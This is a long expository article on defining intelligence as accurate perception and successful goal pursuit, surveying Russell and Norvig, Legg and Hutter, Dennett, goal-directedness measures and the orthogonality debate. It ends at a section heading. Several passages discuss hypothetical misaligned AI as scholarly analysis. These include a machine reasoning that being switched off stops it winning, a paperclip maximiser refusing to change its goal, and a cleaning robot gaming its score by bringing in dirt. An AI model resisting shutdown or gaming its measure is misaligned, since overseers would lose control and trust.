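# Defining intelligence as accurate perception and effective pursuit of objectives

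## What the definition says and where it comes from

Researchers in artificial intelligence, and some psychologists before them, define intelligence by what a system gets done. Under these definitions, a system is intelligent to the extent that it forms an accurate picture of its situation and acts to maximise its chance of achieving its objectives. Storing facts like an encyclopedia or computing like a calculator does not by itself make something intelligent. This wording combines definitions from nearly ninety years of psychology and computer science, several of which mention only action and treat perception as one of the means to it. The definition applies to people, animals and machines, and legislators have borrowed some of its vocabulary to settle which computer programs count as AI.

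### Agents, environments and objectives

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, a university textbook first published in 1995, organised the whole subject around the idea of an agent, which is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them. A person does so with eyes and hands, a robot with cameras and motors, and a program with incoming network packets and outgoing files. The environment is the part of the world outside the agent that it gets information from and can affect. Each piece of information the agent receives is a percept, and all the percepts up to a given moment form its percept sequence.

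In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig explain the rest with a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of only two squares, A and B. At each step it perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple rule is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. A rule like this, which fixes the agent's action after each possible history of percepts and actions, is a policy. Russell and Norvig call it an "agent function". They picture it as a table with one row for every possible percept sequence, which is infinitely long unless the sequences have a maximum length. The table describes the machine's behaviour from the outside. A program inside the machine produces that behaviour, and many different programs could produce the same table.

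Judging whether the policy in the table is good also requires an objective (or goal), which is the outcome, or ranking of outcomes, by which an observer judges the agent's success. Russell and Norvig assume that the machine earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, that clean squares stay clean, and that its sensors are always right. If it starts on square A with both squares dirty, it sucks, moves and sucks again, and both squares are clean from the third step on. If points are counted after each action, it collects 1,998 of a conceivable 2,000, and no other policy does better, so Russell and Norvig judge the machine rational. If each movement instead loses a point, the machine performs poorly, though nothing inside it has changed. It keeps shuttling between two clean squares until the thousandth step and ends with 1,000 points, while a machine that stopped after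 cleaning B would end with 1,997.

Rationality therefore depends on the objective, on the agent's prior knowledge, on the actions open to it and on its percept sequence so far. For each possible percept sequence, Russell and Norvig's rational agent selects the action with the best expected result by the objective, given those percepts and whatever knowledge its designer built in. "Expected" has a precise sense here. An action *a* may lead to various outcomes *o*, each with some probability P(*o* | *a*) and some value U(*o*). The expected utility of the action is the average of those values, each weighted by its probability:

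EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all the outcomes *o*.

If the objective is a yes-or-no goal, worth 1 when the agent reaches it and 0 when it does not, expected utility equals the probability of success. Maximising the chance of achieving a goal is in that sense the simplest case of maximising expected utility.

### The main wordings, from 1939 to 2026

An early version of the definition comes from human intelligence testing. In 1939 David Wechsler, the psychologist after whom several IQ tests are named, wrote of a person's global capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally, and to deal effectively with" the environment, according to Illinois State University's *WISC-IV (2003)* (2015). He repeated this nearly word for word in 1958. Lancaster University's *Intelligence* lists the later version with a 1985 definition by another psychologist, Robert Sternberg, who spoke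 of "purposive adaptation to, selection and shaping of, real-world environments". Wechsler listed rational thinking separately, but most versions by computer scientists do not.

John McCarthy, who had helped to found AI research half a century earlier, defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" presumably leaves out strength, money and luck, which also help people reach their goals. But when asked whether there was a solid definition that did not refer back to human intelligence, McCarthy answered "Not yet", because researchers could not say in general which kinds of computational procedure they wanted to call intelligent.

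Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, were more hopeful. They gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. Some definitions belong to other families. Edwin Boring (1923) equated intelligence with whatever intelligence tests measure, and V. A. C. Henmon (1921) counted "knowledge possessed" as part of it. But many others resemble that of the engineer James Albus (1991), who defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, and appropriate action as "that which increases the probability of success". Legg and Hutter extracted three common features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some objective, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different objectives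 and environments. Their own definition combines these features: intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It does not mention learning or understanding because Legg and Hutter regard them as implicit, since an agent without them would not succeed in very many environments. They also turned the definition into a formula, which adds up an agent's expected success over all computable environments.

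Russell has stated the idea repeatedly in his own name. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), he reduced intelligence to "the ability to act successfully". In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, he measured people's intelligence by how far their actions "can be expected to achieve" their objectives, and gave a parallel definition for machines. In his view, perceiving, learning and inventing count toward intelligence through what they contribute to successful action. He presents this as the conception that AI researchers have used from the start, but he has reservations about it. He spends much of the book arguing that people should stop building machines to this pattern, because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly.

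Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns against building superhuman AI, divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare intelligence with an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost no parts in common, but both are engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, anything that predicts and steers is to that extent intelligent, however it works internally. For example, the stock market predicts in the narrow domain of short-term share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate.

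They divide the work into prediction and steering because of a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as though it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a value. The probabilities correspond to prediction, and the utility function specifies what the agent steers toward. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reaches a similar pair by different reasoning, the ability to predict the future accurately and the ability to benefit from the predictions. McCarthy, Legg and Hutter, and Russell had all treated an accurate picture of the situation as part of successful action, but here it is a separate component.

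### Thinking or acting, like humans or rationally

Some AI researchers have defined their subject quite differently. In *What Is AI?*, the opening section of the textbook's fourth edition, Russell and Norvig sort the competing definitions by whether intelligence is found in thought or in behaviour, and by whether it is measured against human performance or an ideal standard of rationality.

| | Like humans | Rationally |
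|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Cognitive modelling: does the program reason as people do? | "Laws of thought": does the program draw correct inferences? |
| **Acting** | Turing test: can a questioner tell its written answers from a person's? | Rational agent: does it act for the best expected outcome? |

Each of the four has had adherents. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were cognitive modellers. They wanted their program, the General Problem Solver, to reason as people do as well as solve problems, so they compared the order and timing of its reasoning steps with those of people working on the same problems. By 1965, logicians had programs that could in principle solve any solvable problem written in logical notation.

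Russell and Norvig give two main reasons why acting rationally displaced the other approaches. First, it is more general than the laws of thought, because correct inference is only one way to act well. Pulling a hand off a hot stove by reflex works better than deliberating, and people must often act when no action is provably correct. Second, rationality has an exact mathematical definition, and engineers can often work backwards from it to a design that provably meets the standard. Human behaviour has no such definition. It suits one particular environment and results from a long, largely unknown evolutionary process that is still far from producing perfection. Russell and Norvig compare this to flight, which engineers achieved after they stopped imitating birds and began to study aerodynamics.

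Two advocates of the winning side wrote this history, though McCarthy supports part of it. He wrote that most AI research is about the problems the world presents to intelligence, not about people or animals.

The winning idea was narrower at first. Early AI researchers, as Russell recalls, gave a program a goal in logical form, such as a place to reach or a building to construct, and counted it intelligent if it produced a plan that was guaranteed to succeed. Outside the laboratory, no plan is guaranteed to succeed, and a plan that achieves its goal can still be a bad one, for example if the traveler dies on the way. Probabilities account for the uncertainty, and utilities account for the trade-offs. But with this approach, always finding the best action takes more computation than any real machine can perform in a complicated environment. Russell's answer is bounded optimality, which requires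 only the best program that a given finite machine can run.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces much of this theory to Aristotle, who observed that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, the theologian Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by advising people to maximise the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the eighteenth, Daniel Bernoulli measured value by an internal quantity, utility, instead of money. In the twentieth, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the theory a set of axioms, including transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. An agent whose preferences satisfy all the axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

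When the first AI researchers looked for a notion of intelligence, other disciplines were already using this one. Economists study decision makers who maximise utility. Control theorists, who design systems such as autopilots, look for the controller that minimises a cost function, and operations researchers look for the policy that maximises a sum of rewards. Statisticians choose the decision rule with the smallest expected loss. These approaches differ mostly in name and sign, because minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative. Russell and Norvig call the common pattern the standard model, in which people supply the objective and the machine finds the actions.

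### What a definition is for

Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to call any one definition of intelligence objectively correct. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers who prefer another meaning that "Words are just words." Some definitions may still be better than others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty with the word "probability", and he set out a way of comparing candidate definitions in *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Chen applies Carnap's method to intelligence, as Pei Wang had done in 2019.

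Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one for scientific use. Because the everyday concept is vague, we can't strictly say that the replacement is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than the alternatives. Carnap proposed four criteria for judging this.

Similarity to ordinary use requires that the new concept fit most of the cases in which people have used the old word, although he allowed considerable differences. Chen's example of a failure is defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is easy to measure but has nothing to do with what people mean by the word. Exactness requires rules of use precise enough to tie the concept to the rest of science, as physicists tied temperature to the motion of molecules. Chen faults the Cambridge Dictionary for defining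 intelligence through the ability to understand and learn well, because "understand" is no clearer than "intelligence". A concept is fruitful if scientists can use it to formulate many general laws. Only later research can show this for certain, so in the meantime Chen looks at whether a definition allows tests. The last criterion, simplicity, favours the plainer of two candidates that meet the other criteria equally well.

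The criteria can conflict. In everyday speech, "fish" once included whales and seals. Zoologists narrowed the word to exclude them, which moved it somewhat away from ordinary use but made it more useful to their science.

Carnap also found that much of the quarrel over probability came from people explicating different things. Some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, others the relative frequency of an event in the long run, and he thought no single broader concept could cover both. Disagreements about intelligence may have a similar source. Henmon, who counted the knowledge a person possesses, and Russell, who counts successful action, may each have made precise a different part of the word's everyday meaning.

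## Identifying the agent and its objective

Anyone who wants to judge a system by its success must first decide where the system ends and what would count as success. Russell and Norvig's textbook has a checklist for this. Its later editions ask for a performance measure, which scores how well the agent does; an environment; actuators, through which the agent acts; and sensors, through which it receives percepts. The initials spell PEAS. The 1995 version of *Intelligent Agents* listed percepts, actions, goals and environment instead, which covers much the same ground. For a thermostat, a program that plans car journeys and a chatbot, the entries might look like this:

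| | Performance measure | Environment | Actuators | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat** | Room stays close to the set temperature | Room, heater, weather | Switch for the heater | Thermometer |
| **Route planner** | Short journey to the destination | Roads, traffic, driver | Screen and loudspeaker | Satellite positioning, traffic reports, typed destination |
| **Chatbot** | Correct and helpful replies | The user, and any websites the program can reach | Text on a screen | Typed messages |

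Even these short entries depend on decisions about what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its environment. In the first row, the heater is part of the environment, so a broken heater is an external problem. An observer could equally count the heater as part of the agent, and then the same breakdown would be the agent's failure. For a route planner that only finds the best route on a stored map, the map is the whole environment, so the planner can succeed perfectly while the driver is stuck in traffic. The chatbot is harder still, because its language model outputs probabilities for the next fragment of text, while a surrounding program picks the fragments and may also run web searches. If the search program is part of the agent, searching is part of how the agent works out its answer; otherwise, searching is an action and the results are percepts.

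Russell and Norvig describe an agent as a program plus an architecture, the hardware and software that run the program and connect it to its sensors and actuators. They let the observer decide exactly where to draw the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) makes this step explicit. It requires an agent to be a distinguished entity, one that an observer can tell apart from the rest of the world, before asking what it perceives, does or pursues.

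Other writers have defined "agent" more strictly. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described a weak notion of agency, which required autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the surroundings and some initiative. Their stronger notion added knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), they were already complaining that the term had no universally accepted definition. Russell and Norvig require much less, and Russell applies the word to corporations and nations as well as thermostats.

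Russell and Norvig (1995) care how complicated the relationship is between an agent's behaviour, its percepts and its goals, whether or not its surroundings are physical. They were responding to the objection that a chatbot has no real environment, only a keyboard and a screen. A program that flies a simulated 747 runs entirely on a computer, yet its task is far harder than that of a physical robot inspecting parts on a conveyor belt, where the lighting never changes and the only actions are accept and reject.

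Russell and Norvig also insist that outside observers set the performance measure. Asking the agent how satisfied it is would not work, because some agents could not answer and others would deceive themselves, as people do when they fail to get something and then decide they never wanted it. The agent need not contain any representation of the measure. Observers can still choose a bad measure. If they measure a cleaning robot by how much dirt it removes in the first hour, they favour machines that start fast and do little later. Russell and Norvig warn that if observers measure the dirt removed over a whole day, a clever machine will bring in dirt each morning and clean it up again.

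### Does a rock have an objective?

If observers choose the objective, it seems they could choose one even for a rock. A rock given the objective of lying still would almost always succeed, as would a river given the objective of reaching the sea. A definition that counts these as successes in the same sense as a chess victory would do little to distinguish intelligent systems from other things.

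Russell and Norvig accept part of this. They say that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Their example is a clock, which can be regarded as an object or as a very simple agent that nearly always does the right thing by moving its hands. They call it a "degenerate" agent because it has no percepts. If its owner flies from California to Australia, the clock ought to change its time, but people do not blame it for failing to, because it cannot perceive the journey. Almost anything can therefore be described as an agent, and the remaining question is when that description is useful.

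*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) argues that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, provided one does so conservatively. McCarthy's best-known example is the thermostat, which a programmer's blog post, *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), summarises as having three possible beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. For McCarthy, an ascription is justified if it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it. Supposing that a rock wants to lie still fails this test, because it doesn't help anyone predict the rock's behaviour. McCarthy thought ascription was most straightforward for machines whose workings people already know, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose workings they know very incompletely.

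The philosopher John Searle thought the thermostat failed too. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he called McCarthy's claim his favourite in the literature of exaggerated claims for computers. Searle's complaint is about what a belief is. The definition of intelligence as successful action can leave that question open, because it requires only an objective against which to score the thermostat's behaviour.

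The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned the test of usefulness into a general account. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) summarises two of his strategies for explaining a system. With the physical stance, people predict the system's behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. With the intentional stance, they treat it as if it were a rational agent that chose its actions based on its beliefs and desires. People can take either stance towards any system, but one may work much better. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. For the thermostat, the physical description ("if the room is colder than the setting, start heating") is about as simple as the intentional one ("keep the room close to the setting"). AlphaGo is the program that beat the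 world's best players at the board game Go. The physical description of its main network is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the intentional description of the program is that it wants to win.

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, distinguished pursuing an end from merely moving toward it by what happens when something is in the way. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it forever, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way round. Romeo keeps the same end and varies his path to reach it, while the filings follow a fixed path that leads to the magnet only if nothing happens to block it.

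This test separates the examples quite well. A rock kicked down a hill does not return to where it was lying. If someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat runs the heater longer, but if the heater breaks, the thermostat has no other way to warm the room and just keeps its switch on. A route planner finds another road when its data shows that one is closed. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle, which had looked purposeful until then, carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest with nothing.

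James's test has false positives. A marble in a bowl passes because it rolls back to the bottom whichever way someone pushes it. Dennett's comparison handles this case better, since gravity and the shape of the bowl predict the marble's motion completely. Neither method specifies how much better one explanation must be than the other.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues made Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They call a system a "device" if the best description is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" if the best description is a goal that it pursues fairly competently. An observer records the behaviour and asks how probable it would have been under each kind of description. If the observer starts out undecided, with a probability of one half for each, Bayes' rule gives

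P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device description was a rule that chose the triangle's next move based on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. With 24 such situations and four possible moves, there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) rules, and the calculation averages over all of them, allowing for some randomness. The agent descriptions assumed the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and took a best step towards it most of the time.

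When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions made its path more than 200 million times as probable as the agent descriptions did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its path over 900 times as probable as the device descriptions did. The agent descriptions also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though it needed only 36, so a system can pursue a goal badly and still count as pursuing it. When the triangle followed the walls, it looked a little purposeful, as if it wanted to avoid them, but a rule to turn on meeting a wall predicted its path far better.

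Whether a system counts as an agent depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to another. The calculation classified it as a device when agents had to keep a single goal, and as an agent when they could occasionally switch. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's knowledge and biases. But the list included only four goals, so a system pursuing a fifth could easily be mistaken for a device.

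*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The measure is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a passage, sees cheese on the left or on the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.

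The observer needs a model of a mouse that wants cheese but may pursue it imperfectly. So for each level of success a mouse could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that reaches it, which assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. In this example, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(β × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility and β represents the mouse's skill. At β = 0 the model mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The observer picks the β that best predicts the real mouse's behaviour. Here it is ln 2, which weights the two directions 2 to ½, giving them probabilities of 80% and 20%.

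The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the mouse actually took, minus the same figure for random guessing:

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because β halves to compensate. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making this second score negative if the two need to be distinguished.

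The rock scores zero on this measure. The score cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of available actions, summed over all decisions. A rock has only one available action at each moment, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal its actions cannot influence. In one experiment, they put an agent in a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, and widened the target from one square to four. The agents behaved optimally each time, but their scores for reaching the target fell as it widened. More ways of behaving would have reached the wider target anyway, so reaching it was weaker evidence of purpose. When the method could also search for other goals that might explain the behaviour, the scores stayed high, because each agent headed for the nearest target square as if that were its only goal.

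An observer can still get a misleading result by measuring the wrong thing. If doing exactly what it did counts as a goal, any system that behaves predictably is perfectly goal-directed. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. The observer has to pick something the text affects, such as whether a user's program runs. Choosing the wrong effect can make a purposeful system look aimless, so a low score does not prove that a system has no goal. The observer must also be able to try out other behaviour in the same environment, which is easy in a grid and much harder in the real world. Researchers have since run experiments on the goal-directedness of language models.

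Together, these measures deal with the rock example fairly well. They help an observer decide whether an objective helps explain a system before using it to score the system. They do not measure intelligence, since a simple machine can be strongly directed at a simple goal.

### Systems without an obvious goal

The opposite objection is that some systems seem intelligent but have no clear objective to score. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, accepts that Legg and Hutter's definition suits machines that learn by reward and make decisions. But Ng argues that programs that produce images or videos often have no well-defined environment, goal or reward, and no obvious boundary between agent and surroundings. Ng proposes to define intelligence as the ability to generate further examples of a concept from given examples. To test whether a program can draw in the style of the Japanese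 animation company Studio Ghibli, judges would try to tell its pictures from real ones in a mixed set. The harder the pictures are to tell apart, the more intelligent the program is with respect to that concept. Pursuing a goal becomes a special case, in which the concept is "behaviour that achieves the goal".

One way to defend the older definition is to take the objective from training. Many image generators learn by removing noise from pictures, and training adjusts them to bring the results closer to the originals. That objective is exact, but it describes the process that built the generator. People who ask the finished generator for a picture of a horse don't score it on noise removal, and the picture they like best might not be the one that scores best. Training can also produce behaviour that fits an objective only under training conditions. MacDermott and colleagues raise this problem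 for their own measure when they distinguish true goals, which still predict a system's behaviour in new circumstances, from spurious ones, which happened to predict it in the old ones.

The user's request is a better source of the objective. For an image generator, the request is then the percept, the picture is the action, the user is the environment, and the performance measure is how well the picture fits the request. Russell and Norvig's checklist allows such a short exchange. Their 1995 table includes a program that receives a satellite photograph and prints a description of the scene, and they score it by whether the description is correct. Measures of goal-directedness can also accommodate requests, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that the observer must include the instruction in the goal. An observer who checks whether each picture matches the request will find a very consistent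 purpose in a generator that draws horses for one user and teapots for the next, whereas checking only for horses would reveal no steady purpose.

This covers most uses of image generators, but not all. For a generator that takes no request and only produces invented faces, the natural measure is Ng's, which is how closely the faces resemble real ones. Many requests, such as "Draw me something nice", are also too vague to define success, so the observer has to supply most of the performance measure.

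Ng's definition also depends on this kind of choice, because someone must pick the concept and the judges. Ng says that people pick concepts that serve their needs, so the choice plays the same role as choosing a performance measure. The definition also includes some odd cases. Ng accepts both a species that reproduces generation after generation and a company that keeps making products under one brand as expressions of intelligence. Anyone who defines intelligence through resemblance has to explain why oak trees are not good at making oak trees, just as anyone who defines it through goals has to explain why a rock is not good at lying still.

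### Intelligence and the choice of ends

Once an observer has identified an agent's objective, the definition ranks the means of reaching it, regardless of whether the objective is wise. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* with two people ordering pizza. Alice likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes. If both end up with pineapple, Bob has done well and Alice has done badly, but an observer can tell only by knowing what each of them wanted. Predictions are different because they are all checked against the same world. Two minds' predictions therefore converge as they get better at predicting, but the minds may still steer toward entirely different outcomes as their steering improves.

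The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general claim the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states, with some caveats, that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on which final goal it could have. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means. Bostrom's examples include a mind that wants only to count grains of sand and one that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The caveats allow for awkward cases such as the goal of becoming less intelligent.

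If intelligence is defined as success at reaching goals, the orthogonality thesis nearly follows from the definition. Bostrom used the word in roughly this sense, to mean the capacity for instrumental reasoning, and observed that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. But the definition doesn't prove that minds combining high intelligence with any goal could exist. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible both in theory and as physical machines. The thesis also doesn't establish which goals future machines are likely to have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes some writers for defending only the claim that such agents are possible, then arguing as though they had shown hostile goals to be probable.

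Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a well-known argument for the conclusion that AI could wipe out humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that AI may come to exceed human intelligence and escape human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both premises. But they say that the first is about general intelligence, the sort that people have, only more of it, while the second is about skill at reaching a given goal, which they call instrumental intelligence. If so, the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

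Müller and Cannon think the difference is that people can step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier may carry out an order very well, but the general must keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a child may notice that winning is not really the point of the game. Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", which already involves reasoning about much more than the game. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They argue that a machine intelligent enough to be that dangerous should also be able to reflect on its goal.

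Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that such a machine could consider changing its goal and decide against it. Suppose a machine wants as many paperclips as possible and considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce, and by that standard giving up on paperclips is nearly always a bad idea. Häggström allows exceptions. If a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it met unless the first machine changed its goal, and promised a mountain of them if it did, changing would produce more paperclips, so the first machine would change.

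Häggström distinguishes the Go player's ability to consider a statement from its ability to conclude that the statement is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", a very intelligent machine would recognize that "some things are better than winning" is false. He concludes that all intelligence can count as instrumental, because every example of reasoning he can think of serves some goal.

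Häggström's argument works for a machine that already has one fixed final goal and judges everything by it. Müller and Cannon's best evidence concerns people, who do revise their goals after reflection and act on the new ones. Häggström attributes this to confusion, since people lack clear insight into what their final goals are, if they have any. But that assumes a clear-headed agent would have a single fixed goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. He also admits that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, leaves the question open. If such truths exist and knowing them moves an agent to act, an accurate picture of the world might change what the agent pursues.

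Müller and Cannon have shown that the technical meaning of intelligence differs from the ordinary one. People often count judgement about ends as part of intelligence, and would hesitate to call someone intelligent who spent a career counting sand, however brilliantly. In Carnap's terms, the technical concept is less similar to ordinary use, but it lets an observer measure skill without first settling which goals are worthwhile. Both meanings allow one to say that someone is intelligently pursuing something foolish or terrible.

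### Judging machines by human objectives

Russell sees a practical danger in building machines to a definition of intelligence that ignores whether the objective is a good one. In *Human Compatible* he calls this the King Midas problem, after the king in Greek legend who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this included his food. People who give a capable machine an objective may likewise get exactly what they asked for and regret it. The cleaning robot that fetches its own dirt is a harmless example. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives a more serious one, the programs that choose what people see on social media, which usually aim to get as many clicks as possible. Russell argues that these programs can do this by changing people as well as by showing them what they already like, since people with more predictable tastes are easier to please,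 and that this may be feeding political extremism.

He traces the mistake to applying a definition made for people to machines. It is reasonable to judge people by whether they achieve their own objectives, because they are entitled to have them. Machines have no such entitlement, so he would have them pursue our objectives. Under his three proposed principles, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

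A machine's uncertainty about its objective affects which action is best. Suppose a robot has a plan and assigns a 70% probability to its owner valuing the result at +10 and a 30% probability to the owner valuing it at −20. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot instead announces the plan and leaves the owner free to switch it off, the owner will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = +7. The robot therefore does better by letting the owner decide, but it would gain nothing by waiting if it were certain of its objective.

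This example assumes that the owner knows what they want and reaches the switch in time, and that the robot can learn something from the owner. Russell notes that if no further evidence could ever arrive, the robot could average over its uncertainty and treat the average as a fixed objective. In this example, it would then go ahead for the +1.

Russell describes his proposal as changing the definition of AI from machines that optimise a given objective to machines that are provably beneficial to people. The proposal fits the checklist with one change: the performance measure is now in someone else's mind. It has obvious attractions as a standard for what engineers should build, but it would be an awkward definition of intelligence. A machine that skilfully worked against its owners would count as unintelligent, and people who feared it would need another word for what made it dangerous.

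The change also makes the observer's job harder. Human behaviour is imperfect evidence of what people want. Someone who loses at chess made a mistake, but a machine that assumed they were perfectly rational might conclude that they wanted to lose. Most actions affect several people, whose preferences conflict and are sometimes malicious. Preferences also change, so an observer in 2022 would have to decide whether a machine should serve what its owner wants that year or what they will want in 2035. If later preferences count, a machine could raise its score by gradually teaching its owner to want things that are easy to provide.

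## Judging how accurately a system perceives

Once the observer has settled what the agent and its objective are, the versions of the definition differ on how to judge the agent. Russell judges an agent's actions in light of what it has perceived, so an agent with poor sensors can be fully rational. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Chen, count the accuracy of the agent's picture of the world as part of intelligence. The difference matters most for agents that perceive very little.

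### Poor sensors and failure to look

*Intelligent Agents* illustrates Russell's approach with a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, notices that there is no traffic and starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner and crushes him. Russell and Norvig call his decision rational, because crossing would nearly always have succeeded and he could not have foreseen the door. A radar that detected falling doors would have made him more successful but no more rational. If rationality required an agent to always do whatever turns out best, nobody could build a rational agent, because it would have to foresee the future.

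A blind pedestrian can therefore be just as rational as a sighted one, by acting well on what they hear and feel. A sighted pedestrian who steps into a busy road without looking is irrational, even though no truck appears in their percept sequence, because crossing without looking is too risky and they could have looked. Suppose that a safe crossing is worth +1, a collision −1,000 and staying put 0, and that a truck is coming 1% of the time. Crossing without looking has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01. If looking reduces utility by 0.1 and always reveals a truck, then looking, and crossing only when the road is clear, has an expected utility of 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89. But on a road where a truck comes once in 100,000 crossings, crossing without looking is worth about 0.99 and looking first only about 0.90. Rationality therefore requires a more accurate picture only when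 the expected benefit outweighs the utility lost in getting it.

If a system is judged by the accuracy of its picture of the world, a blind pedestrian scores lower than a sighted one. Asked whether a truck is coming, the sighted pedestrian can look and answer with near certainty, while the blind pedestrian, if there is nothing to hear, can only say that the chance is 1%. That answer is honest and well reasoned but less informative, and it seems wrong to call people less intelligent because they are blind.

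*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* suggests getting around this by comparing minds only when they have the same evidence, since the convergence of good predictors that Yudkowsky and Soares describe assumes that the minds start with the same information. But under that restriction, better sensors could never make a machine more intelligent, and an observer would again have to decide where the agent begins. In a self-driving car, for example, the software that turns radar echoes into a list of nearby vehicles could count as part of the sensor or as part of the car's thinking.

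### Scoring predictions

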